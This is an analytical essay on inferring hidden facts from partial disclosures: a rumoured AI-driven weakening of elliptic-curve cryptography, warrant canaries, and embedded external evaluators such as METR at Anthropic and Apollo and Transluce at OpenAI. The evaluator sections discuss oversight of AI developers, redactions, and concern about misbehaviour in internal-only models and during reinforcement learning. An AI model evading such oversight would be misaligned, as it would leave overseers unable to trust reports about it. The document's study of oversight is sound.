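Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography software of the Go programming language, made the most influential guess. He concluded from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA had told operators to look for methods outside its approved lists, and its examples of such methods included every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. It suggested P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys as stopgaps.

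The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi objected that the NSA had dropped the best-known of these curves, P-256, from its list of approved methods about a decade earlier. Garrett adds that the agency usually approves only one method of each kind, so leaving one out does not imply that the agency considers it insecure. The NSA would therefore have listed 256-bit curves as unapproved whether or not the discovery concerned them, so their absence from the approved list is close to neutral in Milgrom's sense.

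The methods that the NSA kept are better evidence. The NSA would be reckless to send operators of classified networks to P-384 and RSA, even briefly, if it thought either was badly broken. Bellovin infers that AI has probably made no progress on factoring. This also fits the Financial Times report, though a method can be weaker than people thought without being broken. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the newspaper for the stronger claim that the discovery "does not affect RSA".

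By 4 December int08h was calling it the "consensus" that P-256 was weaker than people had thought, while answering "No idea" to the question of how much weaker. But Bellovin and Wang had both cited Valsorda, so some of this agreement merely repeated one person's reading. Cook (2026) observed in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that the rumours had also become more specific. That adds little evidence, because people often fill in details as they pass a rumour on.

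Wang went furthest, suspecting that the NSA had known of a weakness in elliptic curves since 2015. That year the agency told organisations that had not yet adopted these curves not to spend much on doing so. But it explained at the time that quantum-resistant methods would soon replace the curves, and later events fit that explanation well.

Even if the guess about 256-bit curves is right, "weakness" could refer to attacks that take vastly different amounts of time. The best published attacks on such a curve take about 2¹²⁸ steps, or about 11 trillion years at a billion billion steps a second. At that speed, an attack that needed only 2¹⁰⁰ steps would still take 40,000 years, though it would be a major result. One that needed 2⁸⁰ would take two weeks.

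The same arithmetic shows how a larger curve could stay secure. The standard attack on a curve of *n* bits takes about 2 to the power *n*/2 steps. If a new method cut the exponent from *n*/2 to 5*n*/16, a 256-bit curve could be broken in 2⁸⁰ steps, but P-384 would still need 2¹²⁰, or about 42 billion years. The NSA's stopgaps would make sense in that case, but no more than if the agency were repeating its old list.

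### What the companies' deadlines add

In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of "several years out", and critical systems earlier. Cloudflare moved its date from 2029 to 2027. These plans are more informative than adjectives because replacing encryption takes engineers a lot of time and can break things. A company that only wanted to advertise its AI could have announced the discovery and kept the old date. Outsiders can also check part of the promise, since anyone who connects to a website can see which method it uses to agree on keys.

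The mid-2027 dates suggest that the companies did not expect attackers to be reading their traffic by January, but mid-2027 may just be the earliest they could manage. They also had older reasons to move. NSA (2026) had already announced measures against quantum computers, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that the December notice came shortly before a 1 January deadline under the agency's existing rules.

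Britain still wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030, the same deadline as before, although Whitehouse stressed that it wasn't optional. A government that knew of an attack likely to spread within a year or two would probably have brought the date forward, so the unchanged date is some evidence against the most alarming readings of the warnings. It is not strong evidence, because a timetable for thousands of organisations is harder to change than one company's plan, and about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

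### Why bitcoin's fall is not evidence

Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to authorise payments, fell 14%, from about $59,300 shortly after Prince's posts to about $50,900 the next morning, its lowest level since August 2024. According to Torpey, the whole cryptocurrency market lost about $200 billion in 24 hours. On 5 December Caputo and colleagues still described cryptocurrencies as having plunged, and said cybersecurity shares had soared.

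Traders were reacting to the official warnings as well as Prince's posts, and a sell-off was already under way. Four bitcoin wallets that had been idle since about 2010 each moved 50 bitcoins to addresses that hide their public keys, which made some people wonder what the owners knew. The transfers came hours after the government's warning, so the owners may only have read the news. Many traders had bought with borrowed money, and as the price fell, exchanges closed more than $2 billion of their positions, which probably pushed it down further.

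The fall in bitcoin's price shows how alarmed traders were. It could be evidence about the discovery only if people who knew the secret were trading on it, and there is no sign that they were. Other traders had read the same vague statements as the public. They could not tell whether the discovery affected the elliptic curve bitcoin uses, so they would have sold just as eagerly if it did not. Anyone who takes the fall as support for Prince's warning is therefore counting the warning twice.

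It is hard to infer even how alarmed traders were from the price. If they thought the discovery would either destroy bitcoin or leave it unharmed, a 14% fall would mean they had raised the chance of destruction by about 14 percentage points. If they expected it to halve bitcoin's value at worst, they would have raised the chance of that loss by about 28 points. Forced sales distort both figures. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at Bernstein, called the price a "prediction market", but he meant a bet on a different question, whether bitcoin's developers would upgrade before quantum computers arrive.

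### Speaking to defenders while attackers listen

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, studied a speaker who addresses two listeners at once. The speaker knows which of two situations is real, each listener chooses between two responses, and the speaker cares about both choices. Farrell and Gibbons showed that a second listener can destroy the credibility of a message that the first would have believed in private, an effect they call subversion.

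Suppose that encryption method A or method B is weak, and an official knows which. The official counts it as a gain of 3 if defenders replace the weak method first, and a loss of 5 if attackers concentrate on it. In a private meeting with defenders, naming the weak method gains 3 and naming the other gains nothing, so defenders can believe the official. In public, naming the weak method brings a net loss of 2, so the official would do better to name the other one. Listeners who understand this will ignore any name the official gives in public.

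If attackers could do damage of only 1, the truth would be worth 2 and the official could announce it. Ordinary software flaws are often like this, because a company can publish a repair when it describes the flaw. But organisations need years to replace their encryption, which gives attackers much longer to use what they hear.

An official in this position can brief some defenders privately and advise the public to replace both A and B, which is right in either situation. The December warnings followed this pattern. Someone briefed Cloudflare, the NSA informed Britain through classified channels, and everyone else was advised to move to post-quantum encryption, which replaces both RSA and elliptic curves. Prince's "Assume anything" is reasonable as advice of this kind, though it makes little sense as a description of the discovery. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) likewise urges organisations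 to prepare for faster change in cryptography, which is useful whichever method is weak.

The model ignores the fact that officials can decline to answer instead of lying, and normally do. It also ignores the fact that attackers learn something from even the vaguest warning, because mathematicians search harder for a result once they know that it exists.

This kind of secrecy is also some evidence that the problem is serious. Classification in general is weak evidence of how serious the hidden facts are, but with an attack on encryption, the seriousness of the problem is nearly the same thing as the harm from publishing it. Anthropic published its lattice papers, which nobody can use, and withheld the other discovery in the same week, most likely because it considered that one more dangerous. It may also have been unsure of the danger, or have followed the government's wishes.

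### Whether to withhold the details

The argument for withholding the method is that encryption is slow to replace. Once a method is public, every attacker has it, and nobody can re-encrypt messages that spies have already recorded. Secrecy gives defenders time to protect new messages. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings for this reason.

Secrecy also harms defenders. An engineer who can't replace everything at once needs to know whether to start with 256-bit curves or RSA. Outside cryptographers can't tell whether the attack needs two weeks or 40,000 years, and Johnson describes the "increasingly dire speculation" that resulted. People who distrust the NSA also object that the agency spies as well as protects, so it could use a secret weakness until others replace the affected method.

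It is also impossible to know how long the secret will last. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third group could probably do the same. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on cryptography, makes a similar argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports that she did not think the findings showed that current encryption was failing.

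In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser to defend continued research, adding that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". That is a good reason to keep testing encryption, but it also counts against keeping the results secret for long, because outsiders can't judge how much less to trust a system until they know how the latest attempt went.

The companies could have named the affected methods and kept the attack secret, but in early December that would have told attackers where to look. This argument for silence weakens as the guess about 256-bit curves spreads, because attackers can act on a guess while cautious engineers wait for confirmation. If the guess is right, confirming it would now help defenders more than attackers. If it is wrong and the companies stay silent, attackers will keep looking in the wrong place, but so will defenders. The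 companies could also use existing cryptographic methods to convince outsiders that they have a working attack without publishing it.

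## Warrant canaries and what a missing statement shows

A *warrant canary* is a regular statement by an internet company that it has received no secret legal order. The company drops the statement when it stops being true. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners used to detect carbon monoxide. Everyone who spoke in the December warnings already knew a secret when deciding what to say, whereas a company with a warrant canary starts making its statements before it has a secret to keep.

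### How a canary works

Most canaries are a response to American surveillance law. The FBI can send a phone or internet company a national security letter, which demands customer records without a judge's prior approval. The letter usually comes with a gag order that forbids the company from telling anyone about it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court also issues secret orders, some of which cover the content of messages. *What is a warrant canary?*, a 2014 guide by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), says the government has made hundreds of thousands of these gagged demands.

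A company with a warrant canary might state every three months that it has received no government demands that come with a gag order. While that is true, the company has no gag order to break. If such a demand arrives, the company leaves out the next statement, and readers who notice can guess why. Librarians used an early version, a sign saying that the FBI had not been there and telling visitors to watch for the sign's removal.

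The storage company rsync.net was publishing a canary online by January 2008. It signed each statement cryptographically so that nobody else could forge one, and included a recent news headline to show that it had not written the statement in advance. But a signature cannot show that the signer is acting freely. *Secrecy and search and seizures* (2008) quotes the company's own warning that the authorities might still be "using force to coerce rsync.net to produce false declarations".

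Some canaries also give a deadline for the next one. Without a deadline, readers can't tell whether the next canary is late or missing. In a canary dated 28 October, the developers of the encryption program VeraCrypt promised another before the end of November (VeraCrypt, 2026).

### Whether a government can forbid the silence

The legal case for canaries is that the US government can sometimes order people to keep quiet but cannot order them to lie. American courts have seldom let the government compel speech, and the exceptions mostly involve true information for consumers, such as health warnings on cigarettes. EFF knew of no court that had upheld compelled false speech. Just Security's *Twitter's First Amendment Suit & the Warrant-Canary Question* quotes Judge Robert Sack, who suggested in an unrelated case that Galileo's treatment would be less infamous if the Church had only forbidden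 him to say the Earth moves, rather than making him deny it.

The opposing argument is that a gag order forbids a company to reveal a fact by any method. A company that tells readers what a missing statement will mean, and then removes the statement, has revealed the order. The security expert Bruce Schneier called canaries a "high-school trick" that "won't fool judges for a minute" (Schneier, 2016, *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*). Defenders can hardly deny that removing a canary communicates something, since that is its purpose. They have a stronger argument that the company's only alternative is to keep publishing a false statement.

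In *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, Wexler (2014) argued that courts should let the government force someone to publish a false canary only if the order passes strict scrutiny, the toughest constitutional test, which requires a measure to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. She also thought that if gag orders survived the toughest challenges, forced canaries might too. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since upheld gag orders under strict scrutiny. This weakens the case for canaries, although judges may still find a forced lie worse than forced silence.

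No American court appears to have decided whether the government can force a company to keep publishing a canary that has become false. EFF advises a company that receives a demand it must keep secret to ask a court for permission before dropping its canary. It also advises leaving a few months between the period a statement covers and its publication, so that a court has time to rule.

The closest case began in 2014, when Twitter asked to publish how many national security demands it had received, including when the number was zero. The government conceded that a company that had never received one could say so. But it maintained that a company that had received one type of demand could not deny receiving another, because even an implied answer might reveal intelligence methods (Just Security's *US Government Makes Slight Concession in Twitter's Warrant-Canary Suit*).

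In 2015 Congress let recipients of national security demands report how many they had received in broad bands that start at zero. A company with several surveillance court orders but no national security letters might have to report "0–499" letters. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit upheld the government's refusal to let Twitter give more detail, because adversaries could learn which services to avoid and which to use. The judges said they had relied mainly on classified evidence they could not describe. Even Twitter's lawyer, who had passed a background check, was not allowed to read it, so outsiders have to take part of the reasoning on trust.

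Other countries can pass laws against using a canary to signal a warrant. Open University's *Resisting Access Requests* warns that in Australia, silently removing a canary is unlawful for several types of warrant.

### What happened when canaries lapsed

Apple said in its first transparency report, in 2013, that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the provision behind the bulk collection of phone records. Emptywheel's *About Apple's Dead Warrant Canary* noted that the next two reports omitted this statement. Many readers suspected that Apple had since received such an order. But the government had just introduced reporting bands, and Wexler thought the resulting change of format made this "probably a false alarm". Apple had also almost certainly received orders under Section 702, and in the government's view those orders would have barred it from denying that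 it had received other types. Techdirt's *Did Apple Keep Or Remove Its Warrant Canary Concerning PATRIOT Act Requests?* (2014) added that Apple still denied receiving "any orders for bulk data".

Reddit's lapse was more convincing. Its report for 2014 stated that Reddit had never received a national security letter, a surveillance court order or any other classified request for user information. The next report, published on 31 March 2016, omitted this statement. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote that he had been "advised not to say anything one way or the other", according to Fortune (2016). If Reddit had forgotten the statement, he could have said so. Schneier concluded that Reddit had received a national security letter, but the old canary also covered other classified requests. He also pointed out that a letter can affect one user or millions, and he could not think of anything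 useful to do with the news.

Riseup, an email provider for activists, failed to renew its canary on time in late 2016. Some users concluded that the whole service was probably under government control. Riseup (2017) explained in February that it had complied with two sealed FBI warrants after running out of legal options. One concerned the contact address of an extortion group that threatened to knock websites offline, and the other an account used for ransomware. The canary was broad enough to cover both warrants, and a gag order had stopped Riseup from renewing it or mentioning either warrant.

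The users who inferred a secret order were therefore right, though others were wrong to fear for everyone's email. Riseup decided that the broad canary had frightened people over minor events and replaced it with one limited to events that could compromise users' security. It was still signing canaries in May 2026.

The storage company SpiderOak dropped its canary in 2018 and said it would publish a transparency report every six months instead. According to PiunikaWeb, the company said that signing each canary took too long because it required three employees in different places to use keys kept on offline computers. The reason is believable, but a company hiding an order could give it too. In *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, Schneier (2018) thought that SpiderOak had either received a national security letter or misunderstood how canaries work, but concluded that "no one knows."

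EFF and four partners set up Canary Watch in 2015 to track changes to warrant canaries. Its list grew from 11 canaries to almost 70 in a year. In its closing notice, EFF described canaries that appeared days or weeks late, moved to new addresses, or vanished and came back unchanged. Some were images or PDFs, and formats varied so much that automatic monitoring was difficult. These problems caused many false alarms. The partners closed the project in 2016, saying that it had met its goals and that the internet at large could now do the monitoring. They added that no court order or government request had made them stop.

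Pinterest's change was one of the clearer ones on the list. The company had reported "National security: 0" each quarter, then switched to "0–249" for the first half of 2015. Since a company with no demands could report zero, EFF thought the switch strongly implied that Pinterest had received at least one.

### How much a lapse should move a reader

Suppose companies are due to publish 10,000 quarterly canaries, and secret orders arrive before 50 of them are due. Every company that receives an order lets its canary lapse. Companies without an order forget to publish 2% of the time, which adds 199 lapses. Of the 249 lapses readers see, only 50, or about 20%, are due to an order. A lapse is 50 times as likely with an order as without one, but orders are so rare that most lapses still come from forgetfulness.

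Most users care more about whether an order threatens them than about whether one exists. Suppose one order in ten endangers every user, for example by demanding the company's encryption keys, and the others concern single accounts, as at Riseup. Then only 5 of the 249 lapses, or 2%, indicate a serious order. If the canaries denied only serious orders, the share would rise only to 2.4% of about 205 lapses, because forgetfulness would cause nearly all of them.

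A fixed deadline helps more, because readers can ask about a missing canary the next day. Suppose that 19 out of 20 companies that forgot the canary then publish it within a week, while companies under an order don't. If readers ignore any lapse that ends within the week, the false alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.1%.

| What a lapse indicates | No deadline, 2% false alarms | Deadline and one week's grace, 0.1% false alarms |
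|---|---|---|
| Broad canary: any secret order | 20% | 83% |
| Broad canary: a serious order | 2% | 8% |
| Narrow canary: a serious order | 2.4% | 33% |

When there are few false alarms, narrower wording makes a lapse four times as likely to mean a serious order. But users no longer learn about smaller orders, which matter a great deal to the people they target.

In the United States, a canary about one type of order effectively covers every type, because the government's view is that a company must remove it after receiving any other type. A company can instead deny having done something specific. *Warrant canaries, security theater, and you* describes Cloudflare's canaries, which take this form. One says that the company has never handed over its encryption keys, and that would still be true if it received an order for one customer's records.

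A fresh canary is reassuring only if the company would have dropped it after receiving an order. If one in five companies with an order kept publishing theirs, through fear or compulsion, a fresh canary would lower the estimated chance of an order from 0.5% to 0.1%. That is a large relative drop, but the chance was already small.

A company can also shut down, which nobody could mistake for forgetting to publish a statement. Ladar Levison closed the private email service Lavabit in 2013 after receiving secret orders, and told customers that the law prevented him from explaining why. Journalists soon inferred what had happened. Closing a business is a credible signal because it costs so much, but few companies would do it over one customer's records.

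### Canaries for AI companies and their staff

An AI company could state every quarter that none of its models, released or not, has crossed a named danger threshold in its safety policy. It could also state that no government has asked it to hold back a model. The second statement would be useful if ARI (2026), an AI policy group, is right that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

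Anthropic has proposed transparency rules that would work somewhat like a warrant canary. Before deploying a frontier model, a company would have to confirm that it had put its safety framework into practice, and outsiders would easily notice a missing confirmation. But this requirement would not apply to models that a company kept for internal use, which were the ones that worried insiders in November.

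If a company stopped publishing a canary about a danger threshold, normally no gag order would prevent it from explaining why, unlike with a warrant canary. In Dye's model, silence is ambiguous because some people have nothing to disclose. A company that had been reporting on its thresholds would have something to disclose, so readers could reasonably suspect the worst if it stopped.

The company would know this too, and would have a strong incentive to retire its canary before it expected to cross the threshold, perhaps by announcing a new reporting format. Suppose companies cross a threshold in 5% of quarters and always drop the canary when they do, but also drop it for harmless reasons in 10% of the other quarters. About 34% of lapses would then coincide with a crossing. If every company retired its canary early, outsiders could learn little from a lapse about whether or when anyone had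 crossed.

A company could also keep its statement true by redefining the threshold or not running the test. A more useful canary would therefore name the policy version and the date of each model's latest test. A law requiring the statement on fixed dates would keep the company from quietly dropping it. California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risks already gives large developers a reason not to publish a false one.

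An employee's canary would face more serious legal problems than a company's. The First Amendment restrains the government, so it does not protect an employee from a private employer. The employee is also usually bound by a confidentiality agreement from the start. A company that has received no secret order reveals no secret by saying so, but an employee who writes "none of our models has crossed the threshold" reveals an unpublished test result, so the employer could object to the first statement.

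Even if the employer has tolerated the canary for a while, an employee who stops publishing it could breach the contract. Many confidentiality clauses forbid indirect disclosure, and a court would probably consider what the employee meant readers to conclude. The court would probably be reluctant to order the employee to keep publishing a statement that is no longer true, but the employer could dismiss the employee or sue for damages instead.

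Canaries about an employee's freedom to speak are more practical. Someone who has signed no non-disparagement agreement can usually say so without revealing company secrets, and can stop saying so after signing one. If the agreement is secret, as OpenAI's was, stopping might breach it. But an employer that sued over the missing statement would risk making the agreement public.

The LessWrong post about OpenAI's exit agreements called such statements canaries. But the silence of most former employees revealed little about who was still bound, because they had never published a regular statement whose absence readers could notice.

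## Outside examiners with access to company secrets

Employees of an AI company can seldom publish a worrying test result, but the company can let an outsider read it. An *outside examiner* is an independent body that sees a company's secrets under agreed terms and reports its conclusions to others. Public warnings come only from insiders alarmed enough to come forward, but the company appoints an examiner before anyone knows what the examiner will find, so the examiner's report avoids that selection bias.

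### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. In an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 published in September 2026, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to test the model. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

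Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late. A model can do harm inside a company long before its release, and the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let evaluators work inside the company, and on 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had started. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the team's access as "employee-like". It says Anthropic doesn't publish the information because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access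 to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI's Sam Altman had also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot that followed appeared much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

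Two of these examiners have described their terms in some detail. Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research did so in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in posts quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks |
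| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests and records |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information |
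| Notable limit | Anthropic can end the arrangement | Apollo can publish what staff said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

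The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most to outsiders, because the employees who spoke to Axios in November were worried about those models. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will read only about released models. If an internal-only model did badly, Transluce's public report could be accurate and still reassure readers too much.

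Apollo's rule about staff conversations could have a similar effect. An OpenAI employee could tell Apollo about a danger that Apollo could not then publish. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers will at least know that information is missing.

### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research, which is a narrower question than whether Anthropic is safe. Jacob Coxon had warned in September that things were speeding up, but had not said by how much.

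METR worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and studied benchmark scores, the computing power used in training, headcount and how staff used AI. The scores covered unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not ask to try them. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

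Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. After October 2025 the scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions, for instance about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

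METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If so, and if the overall rate has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR was confident that the speed-up had not come from faster growth in computing power, but it was much less sure how much came from AI and how much from other causes. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

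In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who can set up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run to finish.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR wrote that it could freely share its broadest conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks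 and forecasts.

Redactions had mattered less in some of METR's earlier work. In a March review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) mentioned five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR stated that it had noted every redaction important to its conclusions.

### What readers can rely on

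Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, accepts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie. But Cotra argues that these scientists should not have to trust an evaluator's judgement on hard scientific questions, and should be able to read the evidence and form their own views.

Readers can be fairly confident in the November report's account of the process, because Anthropic knows the same facts and could have objected. Instead, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

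Readers can partly judge the main estimate because METR published the results of its alternative analyses. On the benchmarks alone, the speed-up could be anywhere from slight to nearly threefold. METR also used evidence that readers can't see, but its final range of roughly 1.3 to 3 is about as wide as the benchmark range, so that evidence probably didn't narrow the estimate much.

The hidden evidence matters more for explaining the speed-up. Outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

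If readers doubt an examiner's independence, they should discount its reassurances more than its warnings. Suppose 10% of companies have a serious hidden problem, and an independent examiner reports a problem in 80% of those companies and in 5% of the others. An adverse report raises the probability of a problem to 64%, and a clean one lowers it to 2.3%. Now suppose that, to keep its access, the examiner turns half of its adverse reports into clean ones, regardless of whether they are right. The remaining adverse reports still raise the probability to 64%, but a clean report lowers it only to 6.4%.

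It is hard to say whether the doubled speed was bad news for Anthropic. The finding supports the fear that AI is advancing too fast to control. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may be pleased that its models are improving twice as fast.

### The August risk report

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report was more clearly unwelcome. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which, Brinsa recounts, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would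 have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate but left out its doubts, and only someone who had read both the public and private versions could have noticed. Examiners are well suited to reporting this kind of discrepancy, because they can say that a company is less certain in private than in public without revealing much about how it trains its models.

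METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, when it reviewed the February risk report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low but judged that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. These reviews are good evidence that METR does not approve whatever Anthropic writes. But in both cases METR accepted that the risk was low, so the reviews do not show what would happen if it found that the risk was high.

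### The comparison with bank examiners

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records. But the law makes their ratings and criticisms confidential, and neither the examiners nor the bank may publish them without the regulator's permission.

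Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023, the day after customers withdrew $42 billion. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured. In a review of its own supervision, published seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve disclosed that the bank had 31 open warnings from examiners about its safety and soundness, roughly three times the average for similar banks. Depositors had not seen any of these warnings. The examiners had criticised the bank's risk management, its plans for coping with a loss of deposits and, later, its modelling of interest-rate changes.

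Suppose that one such bank in 200 fails in a given year, and that a bank about to fail is ten times as likely as others to have so many warnings. A depositor who knew about them should have put the chance of failure at about 5%. Even at that low chance, many businesses would probably have withdrawn their deposits, because they can move their money in an afternoon. The main argument for secrecy is that a published warning could cause a run on a bank that would otherwise have recovered.

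Secrecy was only part of the reason depositors were caught out. The bank's published accounts showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it intended to hold to maturity, almost as much as its $16 billion of equity. Most depositors seem to have paid little attention to these losses until March. The examiners were also slow. They rated the bank satisfactory until 2022, and the Federal Reserve concluded that they had not done enough to make it fix its problems. Still, they knew about serious weaknesses for more than a year, and their work gave people outside the bank no warning.

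Bank examiners can do some good in private because regulators can fine a bank or restrict its growth. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence depends much more on what it can publish. An adverse report would also be unlikely to drain an AI company's funds overnight. AI companies have technical secrets that could help rivals or attackers, which is a reason to redact details but not to keep an examiner's conclusions secret.

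### Objections and possible rules

Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to dismiss to be a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during the November assessment or shortly before it. That person declined the offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

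These ties are a weakness, but they are hard to avoid when few people outside the companies understand the most advanced models. METR depends on Anthropic for access, and has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It does not depend on Anthropic for money, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

The team's size is also a fair concern, since two and a half people working for eleven weeks do about half a year of one person's work. METR now has six people at Anthropic and the money to hire more. But Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. A larger team would not help readers much if nobody else could repeat its tests.

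Anthropic can also influence what METR examines. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question, so the change does not show that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. Readers know about the change only because METR disclosed it. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested from OpenAI, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected Transluce's conclusions, and every examiner could adopt the same rule.

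Redaction is harder to police, because the same passage can contain a trade secret and an embarrassing fact. Apollo's agreement forbids redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable, but someone has to decide which redactions break that rule. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is more independent than management but still part of the same organisation.

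Cotra wants companies to publish enough detail for competitors to copy their safety practices. Anthropic fears that competitors would learn how to build powerful models faster. The conflict is greatest in a report like METR's, because the evidence about what sped up Anthropic's research may also help rivals speed up theirs.

Examiners could be required to publish how much evidence a company redacted, what kind it was, and whether they think each redaction was justified. METR already describes the important redactions by topic, which is more useful than a page count because one missing number can matter more than ten missing pages. But it has not always judged the reasons for them. When METR wrote its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about the February risk report, it had not reviewed whether leaving out the non-public evidence was appropriate. In November, it reported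 Anthropic's reason for the redactions but did not endorse it.

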